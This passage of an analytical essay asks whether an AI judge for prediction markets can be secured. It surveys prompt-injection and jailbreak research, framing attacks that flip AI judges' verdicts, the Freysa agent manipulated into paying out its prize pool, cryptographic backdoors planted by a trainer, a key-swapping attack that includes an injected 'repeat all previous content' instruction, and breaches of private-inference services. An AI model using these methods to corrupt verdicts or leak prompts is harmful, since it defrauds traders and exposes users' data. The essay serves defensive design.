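School algebra gives the wrong answer, a = 1.4 and b = 5.6. An attacker could try all the small whole numbers if there were only two unknowns, but nobody has published an efficient method for hundreds of unknowns.

Post-quantum schemes can still turn out to be weak. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that was not yet in use. Shortly before the December announcements, Anthropic published separate results on lattices. Matishak and Martin report that, according to the company, these results had no practical effect on today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Valsorda finds this somewhat reassuring, because the labs are evidently testing ML-KEM and ML-DSA and this was the best attack they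 found. A cautious builder can combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA now accepts one such combination for agreeing on keys.

Confidential evidence is the most urgent case for a shared AI. Hurst points out that upgrading a connection next year doesn't protect traffic recorded today. An attacker could save a supplier's encrypted invoice from EigenAI's published log now and decrypt it years later if the encryption method is broken. A signature on a verdict needs to resist forgery only until the market has paid out and the appeal period has ended.

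Signatures are harder to replace. Hurst explains that clients must remove the old root certificate as well as add a new one, because an attacker who can forge certificates under the old root can fool every client that still trusts it. Removing the old root shuts out any server that can't get a new key, and some hardware may never get one. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. The Proof of Cloud design depends on a TPM to show where a server is. Hurst advises buyers to ask how a device can change the algorithm that verifies its firmware, since the change may require replacing the board.

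## Tests of whether a correctly run model can be deceived

Even if every chip, proof and key works correctly, a planted document can still lead a shared AI to give the wrong verdict. Buterin's 2024 post describes a dilemma over whether to make the model open. An attacker can download an open model, try tricks in private until one works, and then use that trick on the live system. But if the model is closed, outsiders can't check how it works, which makes it little better than a company's service.

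### Rehearsing against an open judge

If each attempt to fool an open model has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 600 attempts works is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. At the GPU price Solberg uses, 600 short runs of a 32-billion-weight model would cost less than a dollar.

Some of the features that make a shared AI easy to check also help an attacker. Hall proposes publishing the model, the prompt and the permitted sources before trading starts, which would let an attacker rehearse for the whole life of the market. Deterministic inference removes most of the remaining uncertainty, because a trick that works in rehearsal will also work at settlement if the evidence and random seed are the same. A market could draw the seed only after the evidence is final, so that an attacker would know only how often a trick works, but this does little against a trick that nearly always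 works.

Buterin's remedy was to hide the model with cryptography, limit and authenticate the queries, and let a DAO govern the training data. He had doubts about it because computing on hidden data takes a lot of processing power, attackers can fool models they can't see, and hiding too much makes it easier for whoever chooses the training data to poison the model.

### Attacking a model without seeing it

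The classic evidence on hidden models comes from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which describes attacks on commercial classification systems from Amazon and Google. The attacks used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misread them. The researchers sent 800 queries, trained a substitute model on the answers and built adversarial examples against the substitute. Amazon's system misclassified 96.19% of these examples and Google's 88.94%.

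A companion paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), offers a possible explanation. Suppose a hidden model approves an application if 3a − 2b is above 10, and the substitute has learned the rougher formula 2a − b. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 2 scores 8 on the hidden model and fails. The substitute's coefficients are wrong but have the right signs, so it correctly indicates that raising a and lowering b will help. With a = 5 and b = 1, the hidden score is 13 and the applicant passes. In the paper's experiments, attacks transferred less well from substitutes that agreed less often with the target on such signs.

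A substitute can therefore be useful without being an exact copy. The same paper cites earlier work that needed 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 weights of one small network. A limit on queries that prevents exact copying could still allow enough for a good substitute. Limits still help, because an attacker who trains a substitute on unrelated data has to rely partly on luck, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that estimates of the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranged from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data.

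Those results are old, but attacks still transfer between current language models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a model mistakes for an instruction. They trained a small language model to write such text for web pages and other material that AI agents read. The attacker model could query its target but not see the target's weights, and it received a reward only when the target carried out the planted task.

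Against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, the untrained attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. Its training method compares several attempts at the same task, and a group of attempts is useful only if some succeed and some fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K is useful is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With groups of eight, this is under 1% when s is 0.1%, but 57% when s is 10%. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker first against a weaker target, GPT-5-nano, then against Luna and finally against Terra. Within ten tries, the final attacker succeeded in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. It also succeeded against six models it had never trained against, in between 21.8% of cases (Gemini-3.6-flash) and 95.4% (DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731).

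An attacker can thus practise on other companies' models, where a shared AI's query limit doesn't apply. But success depends heavily on which model the attacker practises on. The team's success rate against Luna was 87.5% when they started with GPT-5-nano and 1.4% when they started with GPT-4o-mini.

A limit on live attempts is more useful. On a single try, the trained attacker succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini-3.6-flash and 21.4% against GPT-6-Luna. Even the lower rate would mean about 13 wrong verdicts in the 200 markets, worth some $660,000. (The tests used tasks such as shopping and managing code, so the rate for market rulings could be quite different.)

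Authentication also offers limited protection, because a manufacturer whose delivery is in dispute can sign a misleading press release. Strict secrecy would be awkward for traders, whom Hall expects to price in a model's quirks. They can't learn those quirks without seeing its rulings, but each published ruling gives an attacker another example for training a substitute model.

### How defences and AI judges hold up

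Developers have tried to make models ignore planted instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from automated search, trained attacker models and a competition with more than 500 participants. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

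Two of the defences emphasise the user's real request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Of the four filters that scan the input for attacks, three let through more than 90% of them and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

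One defence, MELON, allows a direct test of Buterin's idea of hiding something from the attacker. It runs the model a second time with a secret, harmless instruction in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the planted text. Attacks designed without any knowledge of this defence still succeeded 76% of the time, and those designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy made the attacker's work somewhat harder, but a market with $50,000 at stake couldn't rely on it.

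There is still little research on AI judges in particular. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and selected 45 for review. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks on judges and found success rates of 25.3 to 45.7% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the more resistant models. Both models are now old, so these rates don't describe current ones, but the study's distinction between two types of attack is still useful. An instruction attack contains a command, which a filter can look for. A content attack contains no command and changes how the judge interprets the material, so the study recommends comparing the verdicts of a committee of models.

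*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) shows how effective such framing can be. The judges had to decide whether an AI's reply was harmful. Adding harmless-looking text around an unchanged reply reversed between 57% and 100% of each general-purpose model's verdicts. A single sentence at the start was enough in 39% to 88% of cases. In a delivery dispute, the equivalent would be a reassuring cover note on top of records that show a missed deadline.

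The most resistant models do much better than this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the model do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the model's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they needed the model to take, so the organisers regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

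But the number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. The prizes totalled $40,000, far less than the $10 million in the markets. Attackers also had to hide the attack, which matters because traders who read a judge's explanation might find a plausible argument and no trace of manipulation.

### Backdoors from the trainer

The person who trains the model can cheat without planting any evidence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever decision it wants on any application by changing a few insignificant digits. A dishonest trainer of a shared AI could sell suppliers the same service for their invoices.

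One of their constructions works on any classifier:

1. The trainer adds a component that reads small details of the input as a digital signature.
2. If the signature is valid, the component changes the model's answer. Otherwise the original answer goes through.
3. The trainer uses the secret key to hide a valid signature in the input's least important digits.

Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. Seeing existing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one, and the backdoor can survive further training. But anyone who can read the weights might notice the added component, so keeping the weights secret protects this kind of backdoor.

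In another construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with full access to the weights, the data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including one about lattices. It also covers only simple types of model, so it doesn't show that anyone can do the same to a modern language model. Still, the proof means that open weights are not a general guarantee against such tampering.

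A proof of training would expose the added component, because the agreed algorithm wouldn't have produced it. The tampered random numbers would pass unless the proof also covered where they came from. One solution is for several parties to generate them together. Each party publishes a commitment to a number, then they all reveal their numbers and add them up. For example, 45, 80 and 12 add up to 36 modulo 101. If at least one party chose at random and everyone reveals, the others can't control the total.

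Such a proof is enough if the trainer only supplies computing power, but Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit when the trainer also chooses the data and the method. The proof then confirms only that the computer followed those choices, including any bad ones.

Someone who only contributes training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who plants a backdoor through the labels on poisoned examples. The model has to learn the secret trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the backdoor never gets into the model. In tests on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance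 when it was cryptographically hard.

In practice the defender may not have the examples, which often come from deliberate testing or from investigating a past attack. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply to a trainer who edits the weights or the random numbers. Buterin's proposal to have a DAO govern the training data therefore deals with the weaker attacker, who tampers only with the data. Builders would also have to control how the training runs and where its random numbers come from.

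### Freysa

In November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, with instructions never to release it. Players paid to send messages that tried to get the agent to release the money. The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won $47,316. The winner got the agent to treat its function for paying out money as one for accepting money, and then offered a donation. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) lists the case as an AI incident that caused harm to property.

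Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, notes that anyone could inspect the prompt and source code, so the contest tests the open case. The agent resisted 481 of 482 messages and still lost the entire prize, so a success rate of 0.2% per attempt does not make an agent safe if attackers can keep trying. The rising fee did make repeated attempts expensive. By the contest's formula, one person sending every message would have paid about $53,000, more than the prize. But 195 players shared that cost, and a player with access to the same underlying model could have rehearsed on a private copy for much less.

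The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that players also won the next two rounds. The second paid $12,920 for a similar trick. In the third, worth $20,843, the organisers hid the prompt at first and revealed it over seven days. They also added a second AI to screen messages, according to Lao Dong's *Strange AI flirting contest with thousands of dollars in prizes*. The third round is weak evidence about the effect of hiding the prompt, because players had to get the agent to say "I love you", which the rules of that round allowed it to do.

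Allen and colleagues argue that defences inside the model will be inadequate as AI agents gain autonomy, and that security has to come from the surrounding system. A smart contract that capped each payment would have saved most of Freysa's pot. A market judge is harder to protect this way because the attacker wants to control its normal output, "Yes" or "No", and the evidence has to influence that output. The system can still restrict which sources the judge reads and hold the money long enough for an appeal.

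### A market of models with a human jury

Buterin's September 2025 warning about jailbreaks against an AI that hands out money responded to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch. Miyamura had used a calendar invitation to make ChatGPT reveal a user's private emails, according to ForkLog. Buterin's alternative, which he calls "info finance", is the open market of models judged by a human jury. He argued that it would supply a variety of models and give their makers and outside observers a reason to find and fix faults quickly.

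Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenLayer, objected that such a market needs a correct answer to reward, and that the question of which project deserves funding may never have one. This is a good objection to using the method for grants, but a weaker one for prediction markets, where most questions eventually get a clear answer. Kannan also expected developers to solve jailbreaks "fairly quickly". A year later, Yin and colleagues transferred their trained attacker to six models. Standard fixed attacks failed completely on five of them, but the trained attacker still succeeded on all six.

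The jury can't review everything, and a small random sample would probably miss a single manipulated verdict. Buterin's scheme therefore depends on the outside observers, who would need to earn enough from flagging suspicious verdicts to keep looking for them.

### One judge or five

A variety of models helps only if they fail on different attacks. Suppose that an attack has a 5% chance of fooling any one judge. If five judges fail independently, the chance that it fools at least three is

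10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

If an attack that fools one judge always fools all five, the rate stays at 5%, and the other four judges add only cost.

The evidence is closer to the second case. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, worked 44 to 81% of the time on every other model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The table takes an attack that has already fooled one judge and treats the other four as independent:

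| Chance that the attack fools each other judge | Chance that it fools a majority of five |
|---|---|
| 5% (fully independent failures) | 1.4% |
| 44% | 59% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 81% | 98% |

Attacks that beat weak models transferred poorly to strong ones. None of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But an attacker can win a majority vote by fooling any three of the five judges, so adding one excellent model to four weak ones provides little protection. An attacker who knows the panel can also test attacks on all its members together, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes targeting several models at once as a way to build attacks that transfer better.

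GenLayer, a blockchain for contracts that rely on language models, lets its validators run different models. One validator proposes a result, the others vote on whether to accept it, and anyone who disagrees can appeal to a larger group. An appeal helps if the first group happened to include several weak models, but it can make an attack more likely to succeed if the attack works on most models. When an attack has a 60% chance of fooling each validator, it wins a majority 68% of the time in a group of five and 75% of the time in a group of 11, even if the validators fail independently.

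Requiring all five judges to agree would force an attacker to fool the strongest one. At the rates in the competition, that would take about 200 attempts on average against Claude Opus 4.5, and the same text would also have to fool the other four. Requiring agreement would also make more work for people, because a single dissenting judge would send the case to human review. Kota's three models agreed with high confidence on only 47% of questions, even though nobody was trying to make them disagree. An attacker could also fool one judge to delay a payout, so a market would need a rule for who pays for the review.

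## Audits and breaches of services already running

In November 2026, NEAR AI and Phala, two companies that run AI models in TEEs for paying customers, reported break-ins. According to the published accounts, neither intruder needed to touch the hardware. At NEAR AI, the intruder exploited flaws in the software inside the protected machine. At Phala, the breached server was running in a mode that developers use to bypass the normal protections.

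### Who runs private inference today

Companies sell this kind of service as "private inference". Many ordinary AI services promise "zero data retention" (ZDR), meaning they don't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them, but customers have to trust that promise. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) explains that private inference should replace this trust with evidence, because anyone can compare the provider's open-source code with what the hardware attests. Miller was one of the researchers who extracted Secret Network's master key in 2022.

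Several large AI and technology companies run such a service or are testing one:

- Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs models for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices.
- Meta's Private Processing serves WhatsApp. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), it is among the systems vulnerable to relay attacks, in which a client checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one.
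- Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added TEEs to its Model Vault service in September 2026. The service combines Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.
- OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published white papers on the subject.

These services test whether TEEs can protect data in daily use, but not whether they can do so without a single operator. Apple, for example, still writes the code, runs the service and decides when to update it. If its users' data stays secret for ten years, that will be good evidence that TEEs help a careful company protect data from thieves and its own staff, but much weaker evidence that they would work in a network where strangers own the machines and one of them has bet $50,000 on the AI's verdict.

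Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a path traversal bug in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. This type of flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The researcher who found the bug received $150,000.

Phala and NEAR AI, which both have ties to blockchain projects, come closer to a shared AI. Their services build on dstack, whose smart contracts can control which code receives a service's keys. They also serve other companies' products. The browser maker Brave uses NEAR AI for some chats with its Leo assistant, and Phala's *Private Inference* shows that Phala's gateway can send requests to several other TEE providers, including NEAR AI. But each company still operates its own service. After the November break-in, NEAR AI itself revoked all administrator credentials and installed a fix on every inference server. The many owners of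 a shared AI would have to coordinate such a response.

### The break-in at NEAR AI

NEAR AI's servers used SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models and answers requests. Miller describes how the attack worked:

1. SGLang has a route, an address that accepts commands, for updating a model's weights while the program runs. SGLang can turn data sent to this route into running code, so administrators are supposed to protect it with a password. NEAR AI never set one.
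2. NEAR AI relied on its own proxy, a program that handles requests before they reach SGLang, to keep outsiders away from the route. A bug in the proxy let an outside request through.
3. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used both weaknesses to run malicious code inside the TEE.

From that server, the attacker moved on to other systems. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) lists what was exposed:

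| Part of the service | Inside a TEE? | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|
| One inference server | Yes | Possibly all requests processed there on 8 November, including confidential ones |
| A system behind Private Chat, a discontinued product | Not stated | Names and email addresses of about 100 users, and plan or balance details for some |
| 18 AI agents on an older system | No | Chat histories, settings and logs |
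| Logs | Not stated | Two customers' API keys, which NEAR AI has revoked |

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. But The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) points out that the company hasn't said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day. The company also hasn't said whether the server handled any of Brave's chats, which use a model called GLM 5.3 Flash. The configuration file that Miller cites as evidence of the missing password is for the same model, but this doesn't prove that the attacker reached a server running it.

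NEAR AI attributes the break-in to a vulnerability in SGLang, while Miller also blames the missing password and the bug in NEAR AI's proxy. Miller's account is more useful to other operators because it suggests that a secure SGLang set-up might have stopped the attack even with the same code. A password on the route should have blocked this attacker. NEAR AI could also have written its start-up code not to run without one.

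Nothing in either account suggests that the attestation was false. The hardware correctly identified the software that NEAR AI intended to run, but that software was vulnerable, and the attacker's code arrived later as data in a request. More frequent attestation would probably not have helped, because a new report would have contained the same measurements. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, quotes Cohere as saying that every answer comes with an attestation report, but found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only at startup. Neither check would detect an intruder who got in through approved code, as at NEAR AI.

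NEAR AI has reported no altered answers, but an attacker in the same position could change a shared AI's weights after the measured code had checked them. If the signing key were on the same machine, the attacker could also sign "Yes" when the model had answered "No".

### Two million prompts with false secrets

The largest field test of AI providers so far comes from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), by Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore, describes planting canary tokens, which are false secrets that reveal a thief who tries to use them.

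Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained bait, including passwords, web links, host names and access keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS). Each secret was unique, and the AWS keys belonged to an empty account. If a key appeared in only one prompt to one provider, any attempt to use it meant that someone had read that prompt or a copy of it.

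The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into at least three providers, the first in mid-July, and that none of the three knew until the researchers told them. In the largest case, the researchers planted about 200 AWS keys during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before a model processed them. This suggests the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the provider's system. In some cases the attacker tried the keys within hours.

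Some stolen prompts had a zero data retention (ZDR) setting, which is an instruction not to store them. That setting doesn't prevent an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive. If the service ran in a properly working trusted execution environment (TEE), the intruder should get only encrypted data.

Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace for AI inference, sellers offered models at the lowest prices and kept logs of the prompts they received. One seller, apparently on a home internet connection in France, copied passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. A routing service had also been sending some of its customers' requests to that marketplace without telling them, though it says it has stopped.

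The researchers traced about 2,000 routes between services and found one seller that added roughly 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. For a prediction market, this could be worse than a leak, because hidden text can change the verdict. The signed record described earlier would let a client notice the addition if the TEE hashes the text the model actually receives.

Planting AWS keys in prompts can prove that someone read them, but not that nobody did. If a thief tries a random one in ten of the AWS keys they steal, one planted key would reveal the theft only 10% of the time, while 50 would reveal it more than 99% of the time. The keys would never catch a thief who wants invoices and has no interest in AWS. To catch that thief, a market's operators could plant a false invoice in a test market and watch for trades that only someone who had read it would make.

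### How OpenRouter responded

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to many different providers. On 22 November 2026, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for a particular model. Some of the withdrawals were precautions, so the total isn't a count of endpoints that leaked data. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and notified the customers who might be affected.

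It now plans to run similar tests continuously and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties. Providers must pass a review before their endpoints regain zero data retention (ZDR) status. These tests should make secret forwarding riskier, but a provider could still behave well only on requests that look like tests.

Some of the providers' explanations show how hard it is to define a leak. The Dragos study found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. On 24 November, the Chinese AI company MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's announcement. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account, reports MiniMax as saying that its security monitoring had copied links from some requests, including ones marked ZDR, and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax stopped this on the routes it had identified,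 deleted the links, and found no evidence that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders. But Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised users of three of those models to treat any secrets they had sent as leaked.

TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an AI coding agent accidentally published an access credential belonging to Together AI, another provider whose notice OpenRouter links to. An outsider used the credential to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July. This case favours private inference, because a stolen credential can't expose old prompts if attested code deletes each one after use.

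### Phala's server in bypass mode

OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller, citing a post on X, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter's announcement does link to an incident report from Phala.

Miller believes that the TEE would have stopped the attack on Phala if Phala had used it properly. Citing Phala's incident report, Miller says the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attack also depended on a break-in at Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. The attack had seemed to cast doubt on TEEs themselves because Phala offers only TEE-based inference.

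The break-in probably exposed Phala customers' prompts, since Miller links it to the thefts that the Dragos team discovered. Miller doesn't make clear how many customers were affected. Phala also lost business from OpenRouter, which had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, and sent none after 11 November.

The client's ordinary attestation check should have caught this, because a server in bypass mode should fail it. But OpenRouter's customers were sending their prompts through a gateway, and many may never have checked Phala's attestation themselves. Phala now advertises signed receipts that customers can save when they need proof. A receipt can help establish afterwards where a request went, but to keep an invoice confidential, someone has to check the attestation before the invoice is sent.

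Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems to Phala, in which real customers' traffic passed through software that Phala had left in a development bypass mode. His earlier report makes the November case harder to dismiss as a single mistake.

Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud management system around 1 June to alter protected virtual machines belonging to other customers. It was Phala's second security incident in six months. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that the attacker installed a script that may have read secret settings after the machines had decrypted them. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes and told affected customers to replace their machines and secrets.

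The June attack affects the dstack check that a shared AI would rely on most, which is meant to release secrets only to approved code. If the attacker's script could read decrypted settings, either those machines weren't using this check or it didn't stop the script. A shared AI's owners would need to know which, because the same weakness could let someone change the model's software without a vote.

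### Who checks the checkers

Attestation is useful only if somebody examines the code it identifies. Miller says the only professional audit of this software is the security firm zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. Miller knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) covering this software. Researchers therefore have less financial incentive to examine it than to examine Apple's system, where the award for the flaw was $150,000.

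zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) covers parts of two codebases, which two consultants examined for Phala between 26 May and 13 June 2025. Phala says that the dstack team then switched to a more secure firmware configuration, fixed a flaw in how the software handled links between files and removed a terminal program from the production version. These results are useful, but dstack has changed since then, and the audit didn't cover the whole service that a company builds around dstack.

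In January 2026, a researcher reported that dstack's verification library didn't require clients to check which enclave had signed an Intel attestation report. A client could therefore have accepted a report from an unauthorised enclave (Phala, 2026). Phala rated the flaw critical and had made the check mandatory by February.

Most of the remaining checking comes from volunteers. They collect attestation evidence, match it to public code and look for anything the host could change without it showing up in the attestation. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has published a review of each of the dozens of software images that NEAR AI has released since July 2026.

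These reviews came close to preventing the NEAR AI break-in. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's control routes required no password. In September, it added that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching those routes. But it missed the two flaws used in the attack, a route that could run code and a bug that let a request past the proxy.

The analysis was flawed, and nobody had a duty to act on the finding, which had been public for more than two months. A missing password on a sensitive route is worth fixing even if nobody has found a way to reach the route. Public code allowed an outsider to find the weakness, but it also gave attackers the same information. Neither Miller nor NEAR AI says whether the intruder had read the reviews.

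### The flaw in Venice's encryption

Venice resells private inference from other providers and advertises end-to-end encryption, which should prevent Venice itself from reading customers' conversations. In November 2026, a security researcher known as KTibow reported a way around it. The message format came from NEAR AI, and Phala still supported it as an older option. An attack on the answers would work like this:

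1. The customer's software encrypts a question so that only the TEE can read it. It also supplies a public key for encrypting the answer.
2. This key travels outside the encrypted message, in a header that Venice's server rewrites on every request.
3. Someone who controls Venice's server replaces the customer's key with their own.
4. The TEE encrypts the answer with the replacement key, and the attacker reads it.

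The attacker could then re-encrypt the answer with the customer's real key, and the customer might not notice. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could insert the instruction "repeat all previous content" to make the answer include the rest of the conversation. Miller doesn't report anyone using the flaw to steal data.

Attestation wouldn't reveal this attack because the code in the TEE runs as designed, and the flaw is in the design, which trusts a key that an intermediary can change. The client's software could prevent the swap by putting the key inside the encrypted message, but it would also need to protect the whole conversation from additions. Otherwise, an intermediary might be able to insert an instruction to answer "Yes", which would threaten the 200 markets even if all their evidence was public.

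Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing the flaw. Miller did one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who founded the hackerspace Paralelná Polis, did two. If each review had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. Each review's chance may have been much lower than 50%, or the reviewers may have shared a blind spot. A review that starts with attestation evidence tends to focus on what runs inside the TEE, but this flaw was in how messages reached it.

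For a shared AI, it would therefore make sense to pay for reviews that start from different places. One team could examine the TEE's code, and another could follow a confidential invoice from the supplier's computer to the signed verdict. This would probably achieve more than adding a fifth reviewer with the same checklist.

### Why a physical attack could stay hidden

None of these incidents, as their investigators describe them, involved an interposer or other physical tampering. This is reasonable evidence that software and configuration are the more pressing problem for today's providers. An attacker who can send a request over the internet has little reason to buy $159 of parts and find a way into a data centre. Better memory encryption wouldn't have prevented the NEAR AI break-in or helped Phala's server while the protections were off.

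The cases are too few to show how often TEE services fail. Miller notes that TEE providers seem overrepresented among the three providers that OpenRouter removed, since TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of its roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. It would be better to compare by number of providers than by traffic, because an attacker can break into a small provider as easily as a large one. Even then, one case among three would prove little.

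The lack of reported physical attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The three providers in the Dragos study didn't notice thieves copying their traffic over the network. A physical attack could be harder to detect, and Battering RAM reports that its attack leaves no trace. If each physical attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten attacks did.

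A thief who got one of Dragos's false keys through a physical attack and used it would have set off the alarm, but the alarm wouldn't have shown how the theft happened. An operator who reads invoices to place better bets might never use such a key, and so might never set off the alarm. That kind of operator is the main reason to worry about physical attacks on a shared AI, and these services offer little evidence about the risk. They belong to companies that would lose customers if they were caught, and no anonymous server owner stood to gain $10 million in markets by opening the server.

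## Who can change or stop a shared AI

NEAR AI could respond to its break-in without asking anyone, but a shared AI has no single company in charge. Its owners need rules for who can change the model and who can stop it. Spreading the machines among many owners doesn't automatically give them all a say in those decisions.

### How World splits its iris codes

World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, already divides control of sensitive data among institutions. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb so that nobody can register twice, and turns each scan into an iris code, a string of ones and zeros. In May 2024, the Worldcoin Foundation, the project's steward, announced that it had converted the stored codes into secret shares and deleted the originals. The next version of the system used three machines instead of two, according to *World*, a November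 2024 security audit by Least Authority.

Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the operators of the system that followed: the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean research university KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither the foundation nor Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, runs any of the machines.

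To find a duplicate, the operators count the positions where two codes differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in two of five positions. For single digits a and b, the difference is

a + b − 2ab

so each position needs one multiplication of secret numbers. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so the operators can do them all at once. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives a top speed of 50 million comparisons a second on H100 GPUs. World had verified more than 18 million people by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*. At that speed, comparing a new code with one stored code for each of them would take about a third of a second.

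A language model is much harder to split among operators. Each layer needs the result of the previous one, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. To write 500 tokens, a model with 60 layers must run 30,000 layer computations in order, and the operators must exchange messages during each one. World's rule for what counts as a match also needs few changes, whereas a market judge will need new models and new instructions.

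World's operators share the data but not every decision. The scans still come from World's device. In 2023, Fortune found that two of the three directors of World's foundation had been early employees of Tools for Humanity. In July 2026, the foundation still described an open, decentralised protocol as a goal.

### Where one party may still decide

A shared AI can have the same gap between who runs the machines and who makes the decisions:

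| Point of control | Who decides | What that party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root keys for the hardware | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA | Vouch for a false machine or stop recognising honest ones |
| Server hosting | A few cloud companies, if the network requires vetted data centres | Switch off replicas, inspect machines or obey a secret government order |
| Software updates | The developers | Offer a new version with a flaw in it |
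| The list of approved code | Whoever can edit the smart contract | Approve a different program or lock out the current one |
| The weights | Whoever trained the model | Choose the training data, plant a backdoor or stop releasing new versions |
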